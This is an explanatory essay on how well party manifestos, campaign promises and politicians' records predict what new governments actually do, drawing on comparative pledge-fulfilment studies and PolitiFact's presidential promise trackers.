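# How well party platforms and politicians' records predict what new governments do

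## What would it mean for a platform or a record to predict a government?

A party platform, usually called a manifesto in parliamentary systems, is the programme a political party publishes before an election. Platforms, campaign speeches and candidates' past conduct are most of the evidence anyone has for predicting what the next government will do. Political scientists have tested such predictions since at least the 1960s, when Gerald Pomper checked whether American parties had kept their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, cites an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their campaign promises.

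That belief may be wrong, and it is also vague. A party could keep nearly all its promises and still surprise people, because it never promised most of what it did in office.

### Who writes platforms, and why

In the United States, each national party has a platform committee of senior party figures and people from allied interest groups. It works through the spring and summer before the presidential nominating convention. When the party has a first-term president, the White House steers the committee. Otherwise the candidate and a few advisers do, according to Hershey (2024) in *What is a party platform?*. In 2024 the Republicans dropped the usual hearings, and their committee wrote the platform in private under Donald Trump's guidance.

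A small group of specialists inside the party usually drafts a European manifesto, and a congress of members and activists then discusses and approves it, though in some countries the party executive mostly approves it instead (Braun and Carteny, 2026, *Party manifestos and political representation*). *The preparation and use of election manifestos*, based on interviews with the people behind Ireland's 2007 manifestos, suggests that activists may be gaining influence over manifestos in some places.

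Hardly anyone reads a finished platform. One reason parties still write them is that voters learn the contents second-hand, and according to *Party manifestos* (Lehmann 2025), the media pass them on rather well. Parties also write for insiders. Factions try to get the commitments they want into the text, and the strongest succeed. Hershey describes the typical American platform as mostly stirring language for the wider electorate, followed by a long list of specific promises to organised groups.

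Coalition bargaining gives parties another reason to promise things they do not expect to deliver. Where no party expects to govern alone, manifestos are the opening positions in the talks that form a government, and a party can trade away an unlikely pledge later. Such a pledge can also reassure core supporters. Thomson and colleagues point to the Republican platforms that regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion. The amendment would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress, so the pledge was not a forecast of what a Republican government would do.

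Vagueness can also be useful to parties. In *Strategic ambiguity of party positions in multiparty competition*, a comparison of 14 Western European democracies, platforms grew more ambiguous as the preferences of the general public and the party's core supporters moved apart. This is a problem for forecasters, because a clear platform would help them most when those two groups disagree.

American parties cannot make their politicians follow the platform. Voters choose the candidates in primary elections, so party leaders cannot expel someone who ignores it. Hershey's example is Phil Gramm, whom Texans elected to the House as a Democrat in 1978 and who then backed Ronald Reagan's policies. His Democratic colleagues took away his seat on the Budget Committee, but he ran again as a Republican and won. Hershey still thinks a careful reader of platforms can make a good guess at how a party's officials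 will behave.

Much of the academic interest in platforms comes from the idea of an electoral mandate, in which a party tells voters what it will do, wins, and so gains both the right and the duty to do it. Duval, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, contrasts this with a looser view, in which voters express confidence in the winners and leave them to govern by their own vision. Scholars have not settled which view is correct.

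### Pledges and records

A pledge is a statement committing a party to a specific action or outcome that someone can later check. Thomson and colleagues count "we support" as well as "we will", so long as the party backs the action unequivocally. They exclude "we support fair treatment for all" because no evidence could settle whether it happened.

Even with a strict definition, identifying pledges takes judgement. Nine researchers on that project separately coded the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99 pledges, and pairs of coders agreed on 74 percent of them on average. Deciding whether a pledge was fulfilled was easier. When seven researchers used the same evidence to classify 40 pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled, pairs agreed 93 percent of the time on average. So when two teams report different results for the same party, the difference may come partly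 from what each team counted as a pledge.

Real cases can still be hard to classify. *Broken promises?*, Full Fact's review of the British Labour government's first year, rates the promise of 1.5 million new homes in England as apparently off track, which is simple enough. It also lists the promise to put £7.3 billion into a National Wealth Fund as not kept, but Full Fact concedes that this is something of a technicality, because Labour said it would honour the spirit of the commitment though not the letter. Another coder might well have called that promise partly fulfilled.

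Some scholars test whether the themes a platform emphasizes match later government spending, rather than tracking pledges. This method detects priorities that no single pledge expresses, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular law will pass.

A politician's record is what he or she did in earlier office, such as laws signed or vetoed, votes, budgets and appointments, so a newcomer to politics has none. Unlike a platform, a record consists of things the politician did and had to live with the consequences of. But the politician did them in a different setting. A governor's vetoes were made in one state, with its own legislature and voters, and a president answers to different ones.

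Drift is a government's movement away from what it said or did before taking office. For example, Britain's Liberal Democrats campaigned in 2010 on scrapping university tuition fees but dropped the pledge after entering a coalition with the Conservatives (The Conversation, *A beginner's guide to election manifestos and why they really matter*). A government that tries to keep a promise but loses the vote on it has not drifted, although a forecaster who relied on the platform will have been wrong in both cases.

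### Fulfilment rate, lift and coverage

People who ask whether platforms predict governments tend to run three measures together. An invented example keeps them apart.

Suppose there are 40 things a new government might do. The winning party promised 10 of them and carries out 7 of those. It also carries out 12 of the 30 it never promised.

The fulfilment rate is the share of pledges that the party carries out, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. (With real pledges it matters whether the figure means fully or at least partly; in the example each action either happens or does not.)

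Lift is how many times as likely an action is when the party promised it as when it did not. The government took 70 percent of the promised actions and 40 percent of the others, so the lift is 70 divided by 40, or 1.75.

Coverage is the share of the government's actions that it had announced before the election. It took 19 actions and had announced 7 of them, so its coverage is about 37 percent.

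The base rate is how often an event happens in general, before the forecaster knows anything about the particular case. This government did 19 of the 40 things, so the base rate is 47.5 percent, and a forecaster who had never read the platform could do no better than assign that probability to every item. Someone who had read it, and who knew how such parties usually behave, would give the promised items 70 percent and the rest 40 percent. The platform's whole value for forecasting is this shift, which is useful but leaves much uncertainty.

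The three measures can come apart badly, as two variations on the example show.

| Invented government | Promised things it did | Unpromised things it did | Fulfilment rate | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 70% | 1.75 | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| The same, with a longer list of possible actions | 7 of 10 | 60 of 150 | 70% | 1.75 | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| A party that promises routine business | 7 of 10 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 1 | 7 of 28 (25%) |

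In the middle row, the party's promises are exactly as reliable as before on the things they mention, but someone who had read only the platform would not know about nine-tenths of what the party does. Real governments probably look more like this row than the one above it, since no manifesto lists everything a government does. Cowley, in *The Professor Will See You Now*, draws the same point from Richard Rose's 1980 book *Do Parties Make a Difference?*. Rose found that British parties had a good record of carrying out their manifestos, but that a change of governing party had only a limited effect on the direction of policy. Cowley explains that both can be true because manifestos make up a small proportion of what governments do. The rest is business that a government inherited ("Policymakers are heirs before they are choosers," in Rose's phrase) or that any government would have carried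 on.

In the bottom row, by contrast, the party keeps 70 percent of its promises but also does 70 percent of the things it didn't promise, so a forecaster learns nothing from the promise. The maximum lift also depends on how common the action is. If governments do something four times out of five without promising it, a promise can raise the probability to 100 percent at most, which is a lift of 1.25. If they do it only once in fifty times, the lift could reach 50. Promises to do something unusual are therefore the most worth reading.

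Lift is hard to measure in practice because nobody has a list of everything a government might have done. The nearest substitute is the pledges of the parties that lost. Thomson and colleagues found that 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges in Germany were at least partly fulfilled, compared with 59 percent of governing parties' pledges across the 12 countries they studied. Some of those opposition pledges overlapped with the government's own, some were uncontentious, and some were popular ideas that the winners took over. When a losing party promised the same thing as the winner, counting its pledge as an unpromised action makes the lift look smaller than it is.

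The problem is even clearer with pledges to keep things as they were. Governing parties in the same data made 755 such pledges and kept 89 percent of them at least partly, but most of that high rate is probably due to inertia.

A promise can predict an action without causing it. Parties promise what they already want to do, and would often have done it anyway. The distinction matters a lot to people who believe in electoral mandates, because they want promises to bind governments. A forecaster can ignore it as long as promises and actions continue to occur together.

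### What a new government has the power to do

How likely a promise is to be kept depends partly on who has to agree to it. A new US president can do some things alone, mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. By custom, the president's budget office circulates a draft among the agencies and the Justice Department checks that it is lawful, but presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). But an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power given to the president by the Constitution or by a law Congress has passed.

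Presidents can issue executive orders quickly, and a later president can generally revoke them just as quickly. Congress can override an order based on power it delegated. If an order is based on powers the Constitution gives only to the president, Congress cannot directly revoke it but can try to withhold funding for it, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*.

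Appointments are a slower tool, but the courts have recently strengthened them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, has five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They serve staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), and a 1914 law let presidents remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats without giving a cause, part of what the ABA Journal describes as a wider campaign to put loyalists in charge of independent agencies. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the restriction was unconstitutional, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*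 (2026). The Court did not give presidents the same freedom to fire officials at the central bank, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Once their appointees are in place, presidents can also change which enforcement cases an agency brings and which it drops. These changes need no new law and often no public document, so few of them will appear in a platform or a list of executive orders.

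New taxes, spending and statutes require Congress. Presidents sometimes try to stretch an old law instead, and the courts then decide whether the law allows it. In early 2025 Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner, which no president had done under that law before. Lower courts ruled against him but paused their rulings during the appeal, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck them down on February 20, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Court held that the act did not give the president Congress's power to impose tariffs. He could still use other laws that do mention tariffs.

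Courts can stop a president, but they may take a year to do it. A forecast of sweeping tariffs by presidential action would have held for most of 2025. Whether it was correct depends on whether it was meant to predict what the president would do or which policies would last.

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons has far fewer people to persuade than an American president under divided government, who has to bargain over each bill with the other party because it holds at least one chamber of Congress. In Britain, one party holds the premiership, all the ministries and the votes to pass its bills, and the courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The governing party can therefore enact even promises that end up hurting it. The Conservatives put a new local tax, the "community charge", into their 1987 manifesto and had the majority to enact it. It became known as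 the poll tax, and its unpopularity helped bring down Margaret Thatcher in 1990.

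## How often do governing parties carry out their pledges?

British governments keep most of their promises, including the poll tax. In the twelve-country comparison by Thomson and colleagues, British governing parties at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges, compared with 59 percent across all twelve countries. The public is therefore too pessimistic about pledges, but a forecaster who expected every pledge to be fulfilled would still be wrong about two times in five across the twelve countries.

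The published version of Thomson and colleagues' 2017 study covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns. Detailed figures such as the 59 percent come from their accepted manuscript, which covers a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

### From a platform to a percentage

Researchers first read the platform statement by statement and pick out the commitments specific enough to check. They also note whether each pledge proposes a change or promises to keep something as it is, and whether another party made the same pledge or a similar one. Two pledges are similar if carrying out one would at least partly carry out the other. For instance, if one party promises to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 percent and another promises to cut it to 17.5 percent, the larger cut would satisfy both.

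At the end of the government's term, the researcher looks for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees, budgets, statistics and secondary sources, and classifies each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. Anything that happens after the next election does not count, so the method works badly for a promise to reach a target in twenty years, though it works well for a promise to abolish a fee. Thomson's *Democratic Mandates* (2027), a new collection of pledge research, includes a chapter by Juha Ylisalo on pledges that outlast an electoral term.

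A party that promised to cut the rate to 15 percent and got it down to 18 has partly fulfilled its pledge. Thomson and colleagues combine partly and fully fulfilled pledges in their main analyses, because the researchers who covered Italy and Spain had recorded only two outcomes. This makes governments look better, though how much probably varies from case to case. In 2013 Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats signed a coalition agreement with 188 concrete measures and goals. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, their government carried out almost 80 percent of them at least partly and roughly two-thirds completely. Only 13 percent of eligible voters believed that it had kept at least a large part of them.

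The nine coders' average agreement on what counted as a pledge in the Canadian manifesto was 74 percent. This measure is harsh because its denominator includes every statement that any of the nine took for a pledge, so one coder with unusual judgments lowers the score of every pair. Country teams that tested themselves separately had higher agreement, with 80 percent in Ireland, 87 in Spain, 88 in the Netherlands and 94 in Sweden.

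In the test that produced 93 percent agreement on fulfilment, the specialist on each country gathered the evidence, translated it if necessary, and passed it to the other researchers without revealing a verdict. The result shows that people who read the same evidence usually reach the same conclusion, but the test did not check whether another specialist would have found the same evidence.

Coders who count vaguer commitments as pledges will probably report higher fulfilment rates, because vague commitments are easier to satisfy. To deal with this, Thomson and colleagues recoded older data to a common definition, which makes the countries in their study easier to compare with each other than with earlier studies.

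### The twelve countries

Governing parties made 8,547 of the pledges in the manuscript and at least partly fulfilled 5,044. Of those 8,547 pledges, 7,792 were to change something rather than keep things as they were, and the parties at least partly fulfilled 4,373 of these, or 56 percent. The 56 percent figure is the better starting point for predicting whether a new government will do something new.

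The project's book, Naurin, Royed and Thomson's *Party Mandates and Democracy* (2019), has a chapter on each country. The table shows the national rates from Diniz's (2020) review of the book, next to the number of governments of each type in the manuscript's slightly smaller set.

| Country | Governing parties' pledges at least partly fulfilled | Single-party governments | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
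| United Kingdom | 86% | 5 | 0 |
| Sweden | 79% | 3 | 1 |
| Portugal | 79% | 2 | 0 |
| Spain | 72% | 4 | 0 |
| Canada | 68% | 7 | 0 |
| Germany | 62% | 0 | 2 |
| United States | 62% | 6 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 57% | 0 | 3 |
| Ireland | 52% | 2 | 7 |
| Bulgaria | 52% | 2 | 3 |
| Austria | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 46% | 0 | 4 |

The twelve countries' rates average about 64 percent, a little above the 59 percent for all pledges taken together. The lower figure gives every pledge equal weight, so Britain, which has the best record but only 575 pledges, counts for less in it.

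Small differences in this ranking mean little, because the data include only two governments each from Germany and Portugal and cover only social and economic policy in the Netherlands and Spain. But there is a clear broad pattern, with countries where one party usually governs alone at the top and countries with coalitions at the bottom. The United States is the exception, since the manuscript treats its governments as single-party but their rate is no better than Germany's.

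### What sharing power does to a pledge

A party in a coalition has to get its partners to accept its pledges. The book's fulfillment rates are 74 percent for single-party governments with a legislative majority, 66 percent for single-party governments without one, 53 percent for majority coalitions and 59 percent for minority coalitions. The last figure comes from a handful of governments (the manuscript has only three, two Italian and one Irish).

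These percentages mix the effect of the type of government with other differences between countries. Thomson and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that also accounts for economic growth, how long the government lasted, whether the party had governed before, and several features of the constitution. The model works in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Compared with parties governing alone with a majority, parties in majority coalitions have 66 percent lower odds of fulfilling a pledge (coefficient −1.09, odds ratio 0.34), and parties in minority coalitions have 72 percent lower odds (coefficient −1.27, odds ratio 0.28). Each odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. The text of the manuscript has 76 percent for majority coalitions, which must be a slip, because its own table gives an odds ratio of 0.34.

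A 66 percent fall in the odds is much smaller than a 66-point fall in the probability, though people easily confuse the two. If a party governing alone has a 74 percent chance of fulfilling a pledge, its odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85. Multiplying by 0.34 gives 0.97, which corresponds to a probability of about 49 percent, or 25 points lower.

In Sweden, the Social Democrats governed alone without a majority for three terms between 1994 and 2006 and at least partly fulfilled 112 of 129 pledges, or 87 percent. The four-party centre-right coalition that followed had a majority but at least partly fulfilled 92 of 135, or 68 percent. The parties were different too, so coalition government may not fully explain the gap.

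When Thomson and colleagues compared governments only with others in the same country, parties governing alone were still better at carrying out their pledges. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also accounted for who held the prime minister's post, among other things. Much of the advantage of governing alone may therefore come from always having the prime minister.

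Holding the chief executive's post clearly helps a party within a coalition. It raises a party's odds of fulfilling a pledge by 85 percent across all the governments in the data, and by 59 percent in a model of coalitions alone. Agreement between partners helps even more, because a pledge that another coalition party also made has nearly twice the odds of being fulfilled (a ratio of 1.95). Control of the relevant ministry made no detectable difference, although one well-known theory of coalitions holds that each party gets its way in the departments it runs. The ideological distance between coalition partners didn't matter either. A forecaster in a coalition country would do better to look at which pledges the partners share than at which party gets which ministry.

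A signed coalition agreement is a better guide to what a government will do than any manifesto, because the negotiators have already dropped many of the pledges that a partner could not accept. This probably explains why the German coalition of 2013 at least partly fulfilled almost 80 percent of the pledges in its agreement, while German governing parties in the book did so for 62 percent of their manifesto pledges. The comparison is rough because the governments and coders were different. The 2013 coalition had also enacted most of its agreement by the middle of its term.

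Lacking a majority turned out to affect pledge fulfillment much less than sharing the cabinet did. *Governing together in good and bad times* (Thomson and Costello 2015), a paper on Ireland, had suggested that minority status might severely constrain a party governing alone. The raw fulfillment rates seem to support this, at 66 percent for single-party minority governments and 74 percent for single-party majority ones. But in the manuscript's first model, the minority governments have 46 percent higher odds of fulfilling a pledge than the majority ones, and with more controls the difference is no longer significant.

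Two things seem to explain the reversal. Five of the 16 single-party minority governments were American, and the model has a separate term for presidential systems, which accounts for the low American rate. Minority governments also tend to fall early, and the model adjusts for that. Without this adjustment, the minority advantage is no longer statistically significant. Even so, Canada's Liberal minority government of 2004 to 2006 at least partly fulfilled 72 percent of its pledges in just over a year. Pétry and Duval, in *To What Extent Do Political Parties Fulfill Their Campaign Promises?*, followed over 600 Canadian pledges between 2000 and 2014 and also found that parties kept many of them, though the rate varied between governments.

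Parties that govern without a majority are often still in a strong position. Outside the United States, the eleven in the data were all the largest party in the legislature, with 45 percent of the seats on average. Eight of them also controlled the median legislator, the member in the middle of the left-right range, which makes it hard for the other parties to form a majority against them. In Sweden and Portugal, a government can take office unless the legislature votes against it, so the party doesn't have to give up pledges to take office. Single-party minority governments in countries with such rules fulfilled more of their pledges.

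Each additional year in office also raised the odds that a party fulfilled a pledge by a third or more, and each additional percentage point of economic growth raised them by about 12 percent. Parties that had never governed before had roughly half the odds of parties already in government when they made their pledges. Exposure to the world economy also seems to lower fulfilment.

The share of pledges that parties keep differs by type of government and by economic growth, which indicates that parties adjust their promises to expected conditions only partly, if at all. A party that expects to share power or face a weak economy could promise less and then keep the same share of its pledges as other parties. To the extent that parties do adjust, the real effect of power-sharing is larger than the measured one.

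Federalism made no clear difference to how well national parties in the twelve countries kept their pledges. But *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* found that provincial parties in Quebec fulfilled a smaller percentage of their pledges than federal parties did. One reason is that the province shares jurisdiction, power and money with Ottawa and cannot carry out some pledges by itself. Rivalry with the federal government also leads provincial parties, especially nationalist ones, to promise too much. The paper extends the argument to regional governments elsewhere, though its evidence comes from one province. If the argument holds for American states, a governor's platform is a somewhat less reliable guide than a president's.

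### The American counts

Americans have been counting kept promises for longer than anyone else, though they have counted different things. Pomper, who worked from party platforms, published his first results in *Elections in America* in 1968 and extended the work with Susan Lederman in a second edition in 1980. In *Read Politicians' Lips*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in 1996, he estimated that about two-thirds of what presidential platforms promise comes true.

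In *Promises and Performance* (1984), Michael Krukones counted the promises of the presidents themselves, from Woodrow Wilson to Jimmy Carter, and found that they kept about 75 percent. A year later Jeff Fishel's *Presidents and Promises* covered campaigns from John F. Kennedy's to Ronald Reagan's. Fishel concluded that presidents invariably try to carry out their promises and that opposition in Congress is the main reason some fail. (Both results come from a 2012 article that the blog mindstalk (2015) quotes.)

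The gap between Pomper's two-thirds and Krukones's three-quarters may not reflect a difference in how presidents behaved. A platform includes promises that the party made to organised groups and that the candidate may not care about, so a president would probably keep more of the promises he made himself. Fishel's result measures effort, which makes it useful for forecasting what a president will attempt, but the lower figures are needed to forecast what will become law.

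In 1996 Terry Royed, later one of the editors of the twelve-country book, compared the Reagan and Thatcher governments. Many scholars supposed that the American separation of powers would make promises harder to keep, and the two governments suited a test of this because both took office with ambitious right-wing programmes. *Trust and citizens evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) reports that Royed's work and an earlier study by Colin Rallings typically put pledge fulfilment by British single-party governments above 70 percent.

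Under Thatcher, the Conservatives kept their promises to lower taxes, particularly for high earners, sell off public housing and privatise state companies. The Republicans under Reagan at least partly fulfilled pledges to cut certain taxes, deregulate and tighten eligibility for food stamps. They failed to cut other taxes as promised, create a lower minimum wage for young people or introduce tax credits for private school tuition. Each of the failed pledges needed an act of Congress, as did some of the fulfilled ones, and the Democrats held the House throughout Reagan's presidency.

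Averaging the American studies gives a similar result. The Week's *Presidents keep more campaign promises than you might think* reports a FiveThirtyEight tally in which presidents kept 67 percent of their promises on average across half a century of research. This average mixes studies that defined promises differently. *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises* (Pétry and Collette 2009) reviewed 18 earlier articles and chapters, partly to assess whether their methods were valid and reliable. PolitiFact's *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises we reviewed*, one of the newer running counts, tracks individual verifiable promises rather than the broader goals behind them.

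The 62 percent in *Party Mandates and Democracy* is the most useful American figure because its definitions match those for the other eleven countries. It is a limited guide to the next president, though, because the American terms it covers run from 1977 to 2001, before the more polarised politics of recent years. Of these terms, the manuscript counts only Carter's as a government with a legislative majority. It counts Bill Clinton's first term as a minority government, although the Democrats held both chambers for its first two years. The data therefore provide little evidence of how much a president gains when his party controls Congress.

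In the model, American pledges also have 64 percent lower odds of being fulfilled than pledges elsewhere, after controlling for the other conditions. The United States is the only presidential system in the data, so the difference could come from the presidency or from something else particular to the country.

### How much the promise adds

In Germany, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 62 percent of their pledges, compared with 45 percent for opposition parties. If we use the opposition rate to estimate how often things the winners did not promise happen anyway, the lift is 62 divided by 45, or about 1.4, meaning a governing party's pledge was only about 40 percent more likely to be fulfilled than an opposition party's.

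Thomson and colleagues describe the fulfilment rate of the party that lost the US presidency as relatively high, and note that this party controlled Congress in most of the periods they studied. The American lift would be 1.24 if the losers' rate were 50 percent, 1.38 if it matched the German opposition's 45 percent, and 1.55 if it were 40 percent. A lift of 2 would require a losers' rate of 31 percent, which is too low to fit their description. In Britain, a larger share of government pledges and a smaller share of opposition pledges are fulfilled than in the other countries, so the lift must be considerably larger.

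Losing parties get so much of what they wanted because a government can carry out many of its opponents' proposals without breaking any of its own pledges. Thomson and colleagues found very few pledges that directly contradicted another party's, since each party mostly talks about its own subjects.

These lifts are probably too low for a forecaster's purposes, partly because some opposition pledges duplicate the winner's. Also, even an opposition pledge that no other party made is surely more likely to happen than the average thing nobody promised, because some party thought it popular enough to print.

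### Newer counts, and counting by machine

Pledge research has kept growing. The chapters in *Democratic Mandates* cover Ukraine, mayoral elections in Indonesia and a citizenship pledge in India. E.J. Fagan and colleagues describe the pledges that American parties made between 1948 and 2024, but not whether they were kept, so their work does not update the American fulfilment rate.

These rates are hard to update mainly because someone who knows the country's language and something of its politics has to read every platform and look for evidence on every pledge. Researchers in natural language processing have begun to automate both steps. They have built ML-Promise, a multilingual dataset of corporate and political promises, and SemEval-2025 Task 6, a shared benchmark for training models to classify promises as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or broken. Chakrabarti's DPTAS system uses large language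 models to extract promises from political speech and judge whether politicians kept them.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system built for Greece that compares ministers' promises directly with the text of the laws meant to deliver them, and computes a "Political Discrepancy Index". Most earlier systems check promises mainly against news articles or databases of facts.

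Statutes are useful for checking promises because their text is public and exact. But these are promises that ministers made in office, often about a bill already before parliament, so a good score would not show that parties keep their election promises. Passing a law may also not be enough to keep a promise about an outcome, such as the number of new homes. The method would work poorly in the United States, where a president can keep a promise through an executive order, a new appointment or a change in enforcement, and a program that read only statutes would record that promise as broken.

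## Are the most prominent promises kept as often as the rest?

Someone checking whether a president kept his promises is more likely to find PolitiFact than a political science book. PolitiFact, a non-profit fact-checking website run by the Poynter Institute, has tracked each president's campaign promises since 2009. Its results look a good deal worse than the 62 percent of promises that scholars found American governing parties kept.

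At the end of a presidency, PolitiFact rates every promise it has followed as Promise Kept, Compromise or Promise Broken. The table gives the final figures from PolitiFact's *The Obameter*, *Trump-O-Meter* and *Biden Promise Tracker*. The last column adds kept promises and compromises, which is the nearest equivalent to the scholars' "at least partly fulfilled".

| President | Promises | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Kept or compromise |
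|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama (two terms) | 533 | 48% | 28% | 24% | 76% |
| Donald Trump (first term) | 102 | 24 (24%) | 23 (23%) | 55 (54%) | 47 (46%) |
| Joe Biden | 99 | 33 (33%) | 32 (32%) | 34 (34%) | 65 (66%) |

### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap comes from how PolitiFact and the scholars treat partly kept promises. Trump kept 24 percent of his promises by PolitiFact's count, 38 points below the scholars' figure. Counting his compromises as well raises his rate to 46 percent, which closes a little over half of the gap. Doing the same for Biden, who was 29 points below, puts him slightly above the scholars' figure. With compromises counted, the average for the three presidents is 63 percent, almost exactly the scholars' rate. That match is partly luck, because the three range from 46 to 76 percent and the scholars' American data stop in 2001.

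The recount is also rough because PolitiFact rates a promise as a compromise only if the result is still a significant accomplishment in line with the original goal, as Qiu (2017) explains in *Barack Obama's top 25 campaign promises*. Obama cut the number of detainees at Guantanamo Bay by 76 percent but never closed the prison, and PolitiFact rates that promise broken. A pledge researcher might have called it partly fulfilled, so the recounted figures are probably a little low by scholarly standards. PolitiFact also seems to have tightened its definition of a kept promise. In 2017 Qiu described it as one that a president had mostly or completely fulfilled, but under Biden PolitiFact required full enactment. That change does not affect the recount, which adds compromises to kept promises.

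PolitiFact rates verifiable outcomes and gives no credit for trying. This explains why the trackers' results are so much worse than those of Fishel's study, which measured effort, but it explains little of the gap with Thomson and colleagues, who also wanted evidence of results. Two days after taking office, Obama ordered the closure of Guantanamo within a year, and Congress then refused to pay for it. Fishel's study would have counted the order as an effort to keep his promise. An executive order is often only an attempt, and in the first week of Trump's second term PolitiFact pointed out that most of his orders did not keep a promise by themselves. Some only told agencies to start work, while others were likely to face lawsuits or needed help from Congress or foreign governments.

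Results also depend on which promises are counted. Scholars check a whole platform, including its small commitments, while PolitiFact tracks what the candidate personally said. It tracked nearly all of Obama's promises, including a puppy for his daughters and habitat for the Osceola turkey. For Trump's first term it chose 102 of what it called his most significant pledges, and for Biden the 99 most important. Its list for Trump's second term has 75 promises, all of which Trump made himself during the campaign in a speech, an interview, a rally or a social media post (Jacobson 2025, *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump's promises*).

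Presidents with shorter lists of bigger promises should keep a smaller share of them, and Obama, who had the longest list, does have the highest rate. Jacobson and Putterman (2025), in *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?*, warn against comparing him with the other two presidents because his list was five times as long and he served two terms. The second term probably made little difference, because Holan (2013), in *A PolitiFact special report*, had already rated 47 percent of his 508 promises as kept and 26 percent as compromises after his first four years.

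Krukones found that presidents kept 75 percent of their own promises, which suggested that they keep these more often than the promises in their party's platform. That advantage seems to disappear, at least for Trump, when only the biggest promises are counted.

### Counting before the end

A tracker can be misleading in the middle of a term. One year into Biden's presidency, Jacobson (2022) reported in *Tracking Biden's campaign promises, one year in* that PolitiFact had rated 16 promises kept, 3 compromises and none broken. Another 46 were "In the Works", 24 were "Stalled" and 10 had no rating yet. PolitiFact seldom calls a promise broken until late in a term, when the president has had time to act on it. Three years later, it had rated 34 of the 99 promises broken.

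Trump's second term is also unfinished, and most of his promises are unresolved. In *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees*, which PolitiFact published in February 2026 and reissued in May, Sherman and Jacobson (2026) rated about 19 percent of his 75 promises kept, 45 percent in the works and 31 percent stalled. They rated three as compromises and one as broken, the promise to end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours. A later scorecard on PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* lists 15 kept, 3 compromises, 3 broken, 22 stalled and 32 in the works.

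Trump's 3 broken promises, compared with 55 in his first term, don't show that he has become far more reliable, because 54 of the 75 have no final rating. Biden's record gives a rough idea of how open promises turn out. He had 80 open after his first year, of which about 17 ended up kept, 29 as compromises and 34 broken. If the 57 that Trump had open in February 2026 went the same way, he would finish with about 26 kept, 24 compromises and 25 broken. That is a guess based on one president, and Jacobson told the National Press Club Journalism Institute that he could not have predicted where Biden would end up.

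Promises can also be undone after a president has kept them. Just before the 2012 election, *Has President Obama kept his campaign promises?* (Wogan, 2012) listed the withdrawal of troops from Iraq and the signing of a universal health care bill as kept. By January 2017, Qiu listed both as compromises. The United States had sent troops back to Iraq to fight the Islamic State, and 19 states had refused to expand Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, leaving millions of people uninsured.

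### Do the big promises do worse?

Comparing one president's prominent promises with his others is a better test of whether prominence itself matters than comparing presidents, whose Congresses and lists of promises differed. PolitiFact kept a separate list of Obama's 25 biggest promises. After two years, Holan found that he had kept 20 percent of these and broken 16 percent, against 26 and 7 percent of all his promises. Before the 2012 election, Wogan found that he had kept similar shares of the top promises (36 percent) and of all promises (38 percent), but had broken 28 percent of the top promises, against 17 percent overall.

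At the end of Obama's presidency, Qiu reviewed 24 of his big promises and rated 8 as kept, 8 as compromises and 8 as broken. Obama at least partly kept 67 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of the full list. That is a difference of about two promises out of 24, so it is weak evidence that big promises are kept less often.

Biden and Trump, by contrast, did better on the "top five" promises PolitiFact shows for each president than on their promises overall. Biden kept three and compromised on two. In his first term Trump kept one, compromised on two and broke two, which is slightly better than his overall record. Ten promises are too few to prove much, though, and some of Biden's were easy to satisfy, such as building on Obamacare and putting the country "on track" for net-zero emissions by 2050.

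*Which Promises Actually Matter?* (Mellon and colleagues, 2021), the most careful work on this question, measured how central the public considered each pledge in the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. It used a conjoint experiment, in which survey respondents choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters to them. The study then weighted each pledge by its centrality. Compared with counting all pledges equally, this made promises about the European Union seven times as important and immigration promises six times as important, while miscellaneous administrative promises lost more than half their weight.

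Theresa May's government, which had no majority of its own, carried out 69 percent of 258 pledges when all counted equally, but 48 percent when more central pledges counted for more. The four most central pledges were to leave the EU, the single market and the customs union, and to cut net immigration below 100,000 a year. According to Cowley, those four carried almost 30 percent of the total weight, and the government had delivered none of them by the end of that parliament. It carried out four of the ten most central pledges.

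Nearly all of this apparent evidence that central promises fail more often comes from those four pledges. If they account for about 30 percent of the weight and contributed nothing to the 48 percent, the government delivered 48 of the remaining 70 points, or about 69 percent, which is the same as the unweighted figure. Three of the four were also parts of one project, Brexit, which stalled in the House of Commons. A forecast based on the 2017 manifesto would have been right that Britain would leave the EU but wrong about when, because it left seven weeks after the next election, too late to count under the scholars' rules.

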